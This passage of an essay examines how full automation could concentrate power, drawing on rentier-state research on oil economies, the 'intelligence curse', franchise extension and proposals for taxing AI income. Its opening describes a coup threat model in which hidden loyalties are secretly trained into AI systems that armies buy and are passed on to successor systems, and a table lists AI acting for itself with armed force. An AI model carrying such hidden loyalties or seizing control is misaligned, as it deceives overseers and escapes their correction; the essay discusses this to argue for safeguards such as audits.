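A head of government could stage a coup by openly replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answered to the leader personally. Somebody at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later bought. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, they could pass that loyalty on. A small group might also gain an advantage from exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers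 train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and avoid putting one person in sole command of a large automated force.

The secret version is less likely the more people would have to take part. According to the reply that appears to be Alexander's, Sam Altman could not quietly make OpenAI's models serve him personally, because he would need the help of highly skilled safety researchers, and several earlier teams of them at OpenAI criticized him publicly, left and founded competitors. Others answer that a whole company could act together, and that its leaders would have to buy off far fewer people than there are property owners in the world. The protection Alexander describes depends on employees who might object, so it would weaken as AI took over more of their work.

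After a coup, the new rulers could leave every share register and land record unchanged and decide case by case whose claims the machines would enforce. Owners would then keep their property only if the rulers allowed it, much like the princes and businessmen detained at the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh in 2017.

### When title, command and force are in the same hands

Whether an owner can keep an automated factory depends on legal title to it, command of the AI systems that run it, and armed force. Different people usually hold each of these.

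| Situation | Title | Command of the AI | Armed force | What keeps the owner in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company today | Shareholders | Company staff | The state | Law, and people who follow it |
| State that owns the machines | The state | Its leaders | Its leaders | The leaders' hold on the state |
| Owner with a private army | The owner | The owner | The owner | Being stronger than rivals |
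| After a coup | Unchanged on paper | The coup's leaders | The coup's leaders | The leaders' favor |
| AI acting for itself | People | The AI | The AI | The AI's willingness |

A state could most easily bring all three together, because it already has the armed force and can pass a law giving itself the title. It would still need AI systems that obeyed it and not their developer. That is hard to guarantee, since a government that buys armed machines may depend on the seller for software. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite network near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk had no weapons there, but the attack depended on his network.

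A private owner would need much more. The owner would have to own the chips outright instead of leasing them, run AI systems that took no orders from anyone else, make everything the machines needed, and have enough armed machines to hold off the strongest nearby state. No company is close to this in late 2026. Even Anthropic, one of the leading companies, obeyed an export order that it thought was unjustified. With full automation, the owner would no longer need outside suppliers or soldiers, but neither would the state.

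Most owners would have no armed machines, so their property would be safest if nobody could command all the armed machines alone. Developers could, for example, train police robots to evict people only on a valid court order, and require several independent bodies to approve any change to that rule. This would be an automated version of the bargain Winters describes, in which rich people gave up their weapons in exchange for the protection of the law. The rule would bind a government only if someone outside it could inspect the robots and stop the government from changing the rule.

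## What do oil states show about rulers who do not depend on their people?

Most governments get their money by taxing what their people earn and buy. A government that sells oil abroad can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing its people, and it needs few workers to produce the oil. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, employs roughly 75,000 people in a country of about 35 million. Political scientists have studied such governments for half a century, and their findings are probably the best evidence on how rulers behave when their income doesn't depend on their people's work. The evidence is indirect, because every oil state still depends on people somewhere.

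### The theory of the rentier state

Economists in the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay about Iran. He defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). In 1987, the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi added that the rent has to go directly to the state, and that only a few people can be involved in generating it, while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it.

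Oil is one of several sources of income that go to the government and require few workers. Egypt collects fees from ships in the Suez Canal, and Jordan has received a lot of foreign aid. Coffee exports don't qualify, because growing coffee takes many workers and most of the money goes to private sellers. Wages that emigrants send home don't qualify either, because they go to families.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book with Beblawi, concluded that a state that lives on taxes needs a productive population, while one that lives on oil only has to decide who gets the money. People in an oil state may then gain more from getting close to the government than from trying to change it.

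Ross collected several explanations of how oil could keep a dictatorship in power. People who pay little tax may not demand a say in how the government spends its money. This idea draws on early modern England and France, where subjects demanded representation when their rulers tried to raise taxes. The government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep independent groups from forming, or spend more on its security forces. Oil can also make a country rich without giving most people the education and specialized jobs that would help them organize and bargain.

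The political scientist John Waterbury did not accept the argument about taxes. Ross cites his finding that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared the score with the country's oil exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He allowed for income, religion, earlier democracy score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of its oil.

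New oil also raises income, which tends to favor democracy. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 per person, the average in Ross's data, starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Oil exports then make up 22.5 percent of its enlarged GDP, which lowers its democracy score by 0.78 points. The higher income raises the score by 0.24, so it falls by 0.54 overall. If income started at $8,000 per person, the same oil exports would reduce the score by only 0.16 points.

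Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory. The evidence on how oil causes the effect is weaker. Low taxes appear to explain only part of it, because oil's estimated effect shrank by only 17 percent when Ross allowed for how much each government taxed its people. It shrank by 7 percent when he allowed for government spending and by 6 percent when he allowed for military spending. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years.

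A more basic problem was that countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that no list of controls fully captures. Researchers can get around this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their main argument in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800 to follow countries over long periods. If oil caused dictatorship, Venezuela should have become less democratic as its oil income grew. They looked for this pattern in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and found it in only eight. In 19 others, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.

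Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that Haber and Menaldo had failed to compare oil states' progress toward democracy with the progress they might have made without oil. Oil states did become slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries became much more so. The table shows the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year.

| Period | Minimum oil income per person to count as a producer | Other countries | Oil producers |
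|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002 | $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

If the chances in the middle row held for 22 years, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy, one with oil would have a 29 percent chance, and a major producer would have a 15 percent chance. The effect after 1980 also held up when Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data to compare each country with itself over time.

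Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments did not receive most of the money from their oil until the 1970s. The few Western companies that held the oil concessions kept much of the profit until most oil-exporting countries in the developing world nationalized the industry. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. They think this money helped dictators withstand the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s, though they say they cannot prove it.

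I think this is the better reading of the evidence, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy scores within oil-rich dictatorships since the mid-1980s. They also cite studies in which oil kept dictatorships from becoming democracies but had no average effect on countries that were already democratic.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied by region and depended on a country's economic and political institutions. Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic than their neighbors. Dunning argues that rich people often oppose democracy because they fear that poor voters will tax them,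 and that they have less to fear if oil pays for schools and pensions.

Full automation would not reassure the rich in the same way. Latin America's oil money came from a source separate from the fortunes of landowners and industrialists, whereas in an automated economy the fortunes of the rich would be the privately owned machines.

### Whether people watch a government more closely when it taxes them

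Cross-country comparisons cannot show what taxpayers think, so some researchers have run experiments. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, worked with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Indonesia that expected income from a nearby oil and gas block. Canvassers paid one group 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part, then took back 4,000 as a pretend tax. They paid the other group 10,000 with no tax, so everyone kept the same amount. They stressed the role of taxes in the district budget to the first group, and the role of oil money and central government grants to the second.

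In the taxed group, 81 percent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 percent in the other group. But when Paler gave everyone a postcard for telling the government what they thought of it, about 78 percent of both groups walked to a mailbox and returned it. The taxed group did use the postcards more often to ask for better government, but only among people who hadn't heard how the district spent its money. Among those who had learned that only about 30 percent of the budget went to programs and services for citizens, there was no significant difference. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, the published version, concludes that people who knew how the money was spent cared as much about misused windfalls as about misused taxes. (FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reproduced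 seven of eight claims from her data, four of them only approximately.)

Taxes made even less difference in Ghana and Uganda. In *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave people there the chance to sign petitions and donate money to have public spending scrutinized. About half did so, whether taxes, oil or foreign aid funded the spending. A later version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests that the source made little difference because many people pay tax mainly through the prices of goods and barely notice it, and because many feel that all public money belongs to them.

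Some evidence supports both reasons. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* that taxes hidden in prices lead people to put much less pressure on governments than direct taxes do. In another experiment, *Accountability and taxation*, paying tax made people demand more accountability when they had both earned the money and held it before it was taxed. *Owning It*, which reports further experiments in Ghana and Uganda, found that people demanded more of their government when they felt public money was theirs, whatever its source.

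So people who stopped earning wages and paying taxes might still care what their government did. A dividend from oil or AI might even strengthen their feeling that the money was theirs. But these experiments measure only how much people want to hold a government to account. Under full automation, the harder problem is whether a government that needs neither their taxes nor their work has to listen to them.

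### Norway, Botswana and Kuwait

Countries have done very different things with resource wealth. The export figures in the table are Ross's for 1995.

| | Norway | Botswana | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main resource | Oil, discovered in 1969 | Diamonds, discovered in 1967 | Oil, exported since 1946 |
| Resource exports as a share of GDP | 13% | 35% | 46% |
| Politics before the resource | Stable democracy and a capable civil service | Elected government, newly independent | Ruling family that relied on merchants for money |
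| Politics since | Democracy | Regular elections, with one party in office until 2024 | Elected parliament that the emir has repeatedly suspended |

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it found oil. Parties, courts and newspapers already watched the government closely, and the state put much of the oil money into a fund that by 2025 was worth over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway relies much less on its resource than the other two countries do on theirs. Only about 30 percent of government revenue comes from oil, so the state still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. That makes Norway weaker evidence than it seems about how a government acts when it doesn't need its people.

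Botswana is a better test. It was one of the poorest countries in the world when prospectors found diamonds there, only two years after its first general election, and diamonds came to make up a large part of its economy. In 1967, the government transferred mineral rights from the country's tribes to the state, although some of the richest deposits lay in the territory of President Seretse Khama's own tribe. It spent much of the diamond income on schools, roads and clinics. The country is still very unequal, and nobody knew whether the ruling party would leave office after losing an election until 2024, when it lost and left.

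Kuwait shows how institutions can weaken when a ruler stops needing the people who back them. Before oil, the ruling family depended on money from merchants who had grown rich from pearls and trade. In 1938, the merchants used this dependence to set up an elected council, though the ruler dissolved it within months. Once oil money arrived, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. Kuwait's merchants profited from state contracts but lost much of their political influence, just as Britain's nobles had stayed rich after losing power.

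Kuwaitis got a parliament in 1963, the strongest in the Gulf, and it has sometimes forced ministers out. In May 2024, the emir suspended it for up to four years.

Earlier institutions therefore explain part of the difference, but they seem to last best when they don't depend on the ruler's need for money. Norway's voters could remove a government even if it didn't need their taxes, while the only leverage Kuwait's merchants had over their ruler was to withhold money.

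Institutions also cannot explain why some dictators are so much more generous than others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

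Eibl and Hertog think fear of rebellion explains the difference. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and he fought it by building clinics and digging wells as well as by sending soldiers. Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable threat. If Eibl and Hertog are right, rulers who fear their people will look after them even without needing their work.

### From the resource curse to the intelligence curse

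Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI would give every government and large company the incentives of an oil state. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the disputed claim that natural wealth tends to make countries worse governed, poorer or more violent. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI replaces workers, beginning with junior office staff and moving up until companies need hardly anyone.
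2. Companies then earn their money from AI, and governments earn theirs by taxing those companies.
3. Spending on people no longer brings in more money than it costs, so companies stop paying salaries and governments lose their reason to fund schools and hospitals.
4. People without an income have little to bargain with, so they cannot force either to change course.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a government takes 40 percent of all income. It spends $100 on a school, and the pupils later earn $400 more as a result. The government gets back $160, so the school pays for itself. If machines do all the work, education adds nothing to the pupils' earnings and the government loses its $100. Spending the $100 on a power station that earns a data center's owner an extra $400 would still return $160. A government that cared only about revenue would build the power station and close the school.

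Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If the share from company taxes rose close to the Saudi figure, they would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

The argument is strongest as a claim about incentives, and Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. Governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay them. Rich countries spend roughly 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, and Kuwait employs about four-fifths of its working citizens in government jobs, many of which exist mainly to give people an income. Drago and Laine allow for this, writing that powerful actors care about people both because people make them money and because people can affect whether they stay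 in power. Full automation would remove the first reason, but the curse follows only if the second disappears too.

They expect it to weaken in dictatorships. A ruler who gave in to the threat of revolt could go back on the deal later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. Oman partly supports this view. The threat of revolt there changed how the government spent its money, but the sultan won the war and gave up almost no power.

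The argument is less certain for companies. Before the 1970s, a few oil companies collected most of the profit from oil in poor countries, and Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil made those countries less democratic. But most of these companies were foreign and took much of the money abroad. Oil states therefore provide little evidence about what happens when domestic companies collect the profit and spend it on politics.

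A government that taxed private owners of AI would not be a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, because it would still depend on taxpayers, though very few of them. The link between taxation and representation might then work as it did in eighteenth-century England, where Parliament controlled taxes and mostly represented men who owned property. Owners of AI would get a say in return for paying taxes, and nobody else would have anything to trade for one. If the state owned the AI, as Kuwait owns its oil, it would not need private owners' taxes either.

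### Why oil rulers still need people elsewhere

The rulers of an oil state can neglect their own people because they live off oil rent paid by consumers abroad, who have no vote in the country. Oil states therefore do not show that an economy can run without mass consumers.

Foreign buyers also give outsiders leverage over the ruler. Iran's oil exports fell by more than three-quarters within about a year after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. In a fully automated world economy, the only buyers would be owners of machines. Owners in different countries could still refuse to trade with each other, but they would do so to protect their own interests, and the public would have no purchases to withhold. This makes the outlook for ordinary people worse than in an oil state.

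Oil states also need workers, even if few of them are citizens. Foreigners make up roughly 70 percent of Kuwait's population and nearly 90 percent of Qatar's. They build the roads, staff the hospitals and do most of the private-sector work. They cannot vote, their right to stay usually depends on their job, and the government can deport them if they strike. These workers therefore have little power over Gulf rulers, even though the rulers depend on them and could not manage if they all left at once.

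In Iran, the country Mahdavy wrote about, the shah spent much of the oil money on one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978, a small number of striking oil workers cut production by more than two-thirds within weeks. The following February, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and the government fell. The shah had not needed most Iranians' taxes, but he had needed the oil workers and the soldiers. He would have needed neither group if machines had pumped the oil and defended his government, provided that the machines obeyed him.

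Many oil rulers also rely on foreign soldiers. In August 1990, Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days. The Kuwaiti government in exile had enormous investments abroad, but it could not retake the country alone. An American-led coalition did so early the next year, and Kuwait paid about $16 billion towards the American costs. The money helped only because other governments had their own reasons to fight. A ruler with armed machines might not need such an ally and could then ignore its conditions. A small state with few machines would probably still need one.

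Oil income is also unreliable, which has sometimes helped the public. When prices collapsed in 1986, Algeria cut spending. Riots followed in 1988, and a new constitution allowed opposition parties a year later, though the army canceled an election in 1992 when Islamists were about to win. Ross cites a study of Jordan that links falling foreign aid in the 1980s to stronger demands for representation. Oil will eventually run out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. Drago and Laine point out that AI would not run out. Income from AI could still crash, but a ruler would have no reason to prepare for a time when people's work mattered again.

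### Differences that might help

A single ruler would find it harder to collect all the income from AI than a Gulf monarch does to collect the income from oil. An oil field can't be moved, so a government that nationalized one could keep pumping for decades. A government that seized a data center would get chips that become outdated in a few years, and companies could build the next one elsewhere. Yew and colleagues also note that people describe AI as something any country can develop for itself.

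This helps the public less than it may seem to, because it also makes AI harder to tax. If one country taxed data centers to support people without jobs, companies could expand in a country that didn't. Drago and Laine think governments would be afraid of falling behind, though a country whose chips everyone needs would have less to fear.

Competition could also reduce the rents. Suppose it costs $1 to have an AI system do a job, and the only company with such a system charges $10. If five companies offer equally good systems, the price will probably fall to a little over $1, and customers will keep most of the $9 that used to be the seller's profit. Something similar has happened in Botswana. Laboratories can now make diamonds cheaply, and the country's income from mined ones has fallen sharply since 2023.

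But lower rents would not make people's work valuable again. An employer who can get a job done for $1 has even less reason to hire a person than one who has to pay $10. Some of the rent would also move to whoever controlled the scarce chips, electricity or land. Competition weakens the comparison with oil states on sellers' profits, but the main problem, that nobody needs the public's labor, would remain. People would benefit more from having some income to spend on the cheaper services, or from being able to run good AI systems of their own.

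Oman partly supports Scott Alexander's point that a small fraction of an enormous fortune could keep everybody comfortable. It reduced child deaths with resource income of around $8,000 per person. If machines brought in $800,000 per person, that would be 1 percent of the total. Equatorial Guinea's president could also have afforded what Oman did, but he chose not to pay for it.

The most hopeful difference is that many of the countries that lead in AI are already democracies, while most oil dictatorships had weak institutions, or none, when the money came. Oil has had little average effect on democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

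Even so, voters in those democracies kept their jobs. Norway's government would have been in serious trouble if Norwegians had stopped working, paying taxes and serving in the army after 1969. No democracy has ever had a government that could do without its people's labor, taxes and military service all at once.

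## What leverage would people without wages have?

People can bargain with a government or an employer when they can withhold something it needs or do something it fears. Full automation would make strikes pointless and probably leave soldiers and taxpayers with less to withhold. People would still have their votes, but how long those votes mattered would depend partly on why ruling groups shared power in the first place.

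### Why elites extended the vote

Britain gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elite gave power to people who were going to tax it because it feared revolution, and the poor would not have believed promises made without the vote.

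To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose 80 poor people and 20 rich ones have a total income of 100 a year, of which the poor earn 20. The state can tax at most 40 percent, because at higher rates people would switch to work at home that it cannot tax. If it collects the full 40 and shares it equally among everyone, the poor end up with 44. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the economy and give the poor the remaining 40 a year. The poor would therefore rebel if they were left with 20, but not if redistribution gave them 44.

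The elite could pay the poor off whenever a revolution looked possible, but the payments would stop when the danger passed. If the poor could rebel in half of all years, they would average 32 a year from these payments, so they would do better to rebel at the first chance. The vote solves this problem because the poor are the majority and can keep the tax in place every year. Payments without the vote would be enough to prevent a revolution only if the poor could rebel in at least five years out of six. The model therefore implies that a very well organized working class is less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state early.

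The history fits the theory fairly well. The 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed to democratic reform, especially votes for women.

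Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for an automated economy. One is that every attempted revolution succeeds. The model's elite pays nothing in years when the poor would gain nothing from a revolution, and every year would be like that if armed machines could put down any revolt. The other assumption, which countries that are already democracies would rely on, is that the elite can never take the vote back.

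### What happens when the need and the fear both go

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that democracy will probably recede if human labor loses its value. He drew on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, in which elites also needed ordinary people. A landowner had much to fear from voters, who could divide up his estate and farm it as before. A factory was harder to divide, and its owner benefited from tax-funded schools because he needed workers who could read. Industry also brought people together in cities, where they could organize, and states needed them for mass armies.

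Automation would remove these reasons, and Garfinkel adds that it would also give elites more to lose. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters would probably demand more redistribution, which would do less harm to production than it does now. He presents this as a bet and says that theories of democratization are hard to confirm. His other reason for the bet is that dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past five thousand years.

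Trammell and Patel start from much the same point and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They think redistribution will get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to limit taxes to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. This conclusion and the less hopeful one can both be right. If redistribution becomes easier, voters have more to gain from keeping democracy and owners have more to gain from ending it, so the outcome depends on which group can stop the other.

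Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people could lose their leverage over the state without anyone intending it. People influence a state through elections, but also, less visibly, because it needs them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials and so has to keep them reasonably willing. A ministry might use AI to draft its rules because the drafts are better, and an army might buy autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Each decision could be sensible and legal, but after enough of them, ministers who still won elections would rely on AI to advise them on what the law is and how to change it, and few officials would be left who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state.

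The argument is persuasive about incentives, but rich countries already support many people whose labor they hardly value. Trammell and Ho explain this as mutual enforcement. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other rich people's taxes, and they keep paying because they would face the same system if they stopped. But people who only receive support have no part in enforcing this agreement among taxpayers. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who give to the public every year. They note that nobody proposes relying on this, since the owners could renegotiate.

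### Power from being able to do damage

Trammell and Patel's other reply is that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. People whom the economy did not need might still be able to do it serious harm, and technology may spread that ability more widely. Trammell and Patel do not want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they hope societies could deliberately spread enough power among many people for them to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym once physical work no longer keeps people fit.

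In the past, weapons have sometimes affected who has power. Drago and Laine's website, The Intelligence Curse, gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises two objections in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. First, the destructive technologies people worry about mostly endanger other people, and would threaten a state less and less as it came to run on machines. Second, if people could use these technologies to threaten the state, a large free population would be a danger to it, giving the state a reason to watch, confine or shrink that population.

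I find the objections stronger than the argument. Unlike a destructive threat, a strike also takes many people. A union has to persuade thousands of members, so it can usually win only what a lot of them want. If a single person could do enormous damage, the most reckless individual would have the most leverage, and everyone else would want the state to take that power away. The public would need something that large numbers of people could withhold together without doing lasting harm, as they can now with their labor.

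### What people could refuse under each kind of payment

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. The last two columns of the table show who could refuse what.

| Form of payment | Who owns the capital | What recipients could do | Who could stop the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Private owners | Ask | Each donor |
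| Basic income | Private owners | Vote for the government | The government, or owners who avoid the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund (state-owned investments) | The state | Vote for the government, which votes the shares | The government |
| Personally held shares | Each person | Vote the shares | Company boards, or a government that taxes or seizes them |
| Personally held machines with an off switch | Each person | Switch them off | Whoever could disable the switch |

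A basic income would make people customers, but it would not give them leverage over whoever paid it. An employer who halves wages soon has no staff, but a government that halved a woman's basic income would lose nothing it needed, even if she stopped shopping. She could switch grocers, and grocers would compete for her money, but they don't set her income. Owners as a group wouldn't need her spending either. Their taxes would fund it, so when their machines were at full capacity, they would gain nothing overall from selling to her and could use the machines for something else.

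Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lived on payments from the state, they would lose their economic leverage over the state as it gained leverage over them. A government could, for example, suspend payments to people who protested.

A sovereign wealth fund would have an advantage over a tax-funded basic income if companies moved abroad. A country may lose tax revenue when a company leaves, but a fund that owns a tenth of the company's shares is still entitled to a tenth of the dividends. The state could also vote its shares, though ordinary people would have no more control over the fund than they had over the state.

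If people held shares personally, their dividends would not have to pass through the government's budget. But 100 million people with a few shares each would find it hard to act together against one investor with a fifth of the company, and non-voting shares would give them no say. Trammell and Ho therefore think that a fund might represent small owners better than they could represent themselves. People might also sell their shares. One argument for giving them shares they can't sell, rather than a basic income they could use to buy shares, is that many would save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners.

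The off switch is closest to a strike. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn that letting people shut down or destroy important equipment would be very risky if done badly. If the public owned machines that made a tenth of all output, switching them off would cut output by about a tenth. The loss would be much larger if those machines were a bottleneck, such as power stations when electricity was short. Owners would have a strong reason to build replacements without switches, and the public's leverage would last only until those were built.

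### How Alaskans defended their dividend and lost part of it

Alaska has paid its residents from a state investment fund for more than 40 years. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to save part of the state's oil income. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000. The constitution protects the money in the fund, but the dividend depends on ordinary law.

For a long time, voters protected the dividend. In 1999, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the state asked them whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and about 83 percent said no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians followed it. Then oil prices fell again, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but in 2017 the state's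 supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year, like other spending, and that the governor could veto it.

Walker dropped his reelection campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising full dividends. But legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would have produced. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

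Alaskans could punish politicians at elections but had nothing to withhold from them in between. They also did not all want the same thing, because money spent on dividends could not go to schools. Most Alaskans had wages to fall back on if the dividend was cut. People who depended entirely on such a payment would fight harder for it, but a cut would also hurt them far more.

### Whether states could collect the money

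In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can start taxing itself at any time. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, and a ruling elite may prefer not to build a tax system that others could use against it. Modern states have tax systems, but those systems rely heavily on taxing wages.

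Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 percent and profits at 20 percent. If wages are 60 percent of income and profits are the rest, the government collects 32 out of every 100. If automation lowers wages to 50 percent, it collects 30. If the economy also grows by 12 percent, revenue rises by only 5 percent, from 32 to 33.6. With no wages, the government would collect 20 out of every 100 unless it changed the rates.

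In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues estimate this effect for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and output grows by 12 percent. If health care, education and other public services grow with demand, government deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of value added. If governments freeze services at today's level, deficits fall by 1.5 percent. So growth could pay for existing services but not for everything a richer public would want. When foreigners own the new capital, deficits can rise even if services are frozen, because the income leaves the country.

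If a country raised its tax on capital, investors could build their next machines elsewhere, and fast growth would speed up the move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, she puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories also would not need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

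Countries could agree on a common tax, as Trammell and Patel recommend, but a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew the others and no longer feared their sanctions. Land and minerals cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but they generate only about 5 percent of the world's income. A tax that took more than that income would make them not worth owning.

### AI income booked abroad

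Profits can leave a country even when the machines stay. Suppose a British company sells AI services for £100 million, spends £60 million on computing and staff, and pays its American parent £40 million for the right to use the model, leaving no profit for Britain to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country in this position. The foreign owner's rent from AI comes to about 13 percent of the country's output, and the owner spends it on shares in the country's capital. The table compares the effects of different taxes.

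| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| AI rent untaxed | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with computing kept in the country | 5.2% | 48% |

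The robot tax is easy to collect but misses most of the money, because competition keeps profits on robots low while the owner of the AI model can charge far more than the model costs to run. The owner can't avoid the levy by moving servers abroad, since it applies wherever customers use the AI, but can reduce what it owes by booking the income in a low-tax country. When Wossnig accounts for this under the full set of taxes, revenue drops from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output.

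If competition from free models removed the rent, foreigners would end up owning much less of the country, but the government would have almost nothing to tax. A country where the AI's owners live has an easier job, because it can tax their wealth directly.

The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the numbers. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent, and a 30 percent tax on license fees is higher than most tax treaties allow. The 69 percent figure also depends on the owner reinvesting everything. If the owner took its income home as goods instead, it would own none of the country's capital, though output would be roughly a quarter lower. The simulation does not reach full automation, since people in it still earn wages.

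### Taxing tokens

Several American proposals would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and that developers use to bill for usage. A fixed charge per token would be a poor tax. Wossnig repeats the objections that companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a charge that was trivial at first could soon exceed the price.

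Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing a percentage of the customer's bill instead, which avoids the problem of falling prices. Cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts and report the tax due. The country where people use the AI would collect it, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. People who run a model on their own computers would be harder to tax, and they leave that problem open.

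Their tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. That is reasonable while most people earn wages, but it would work badly under full automation. Owners buying AI services for their factories would pay no tax, while people living on public payments would be taxed whenever they used AI themselves, so the state would take back part of what it paid them.

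### Proposals in 2026

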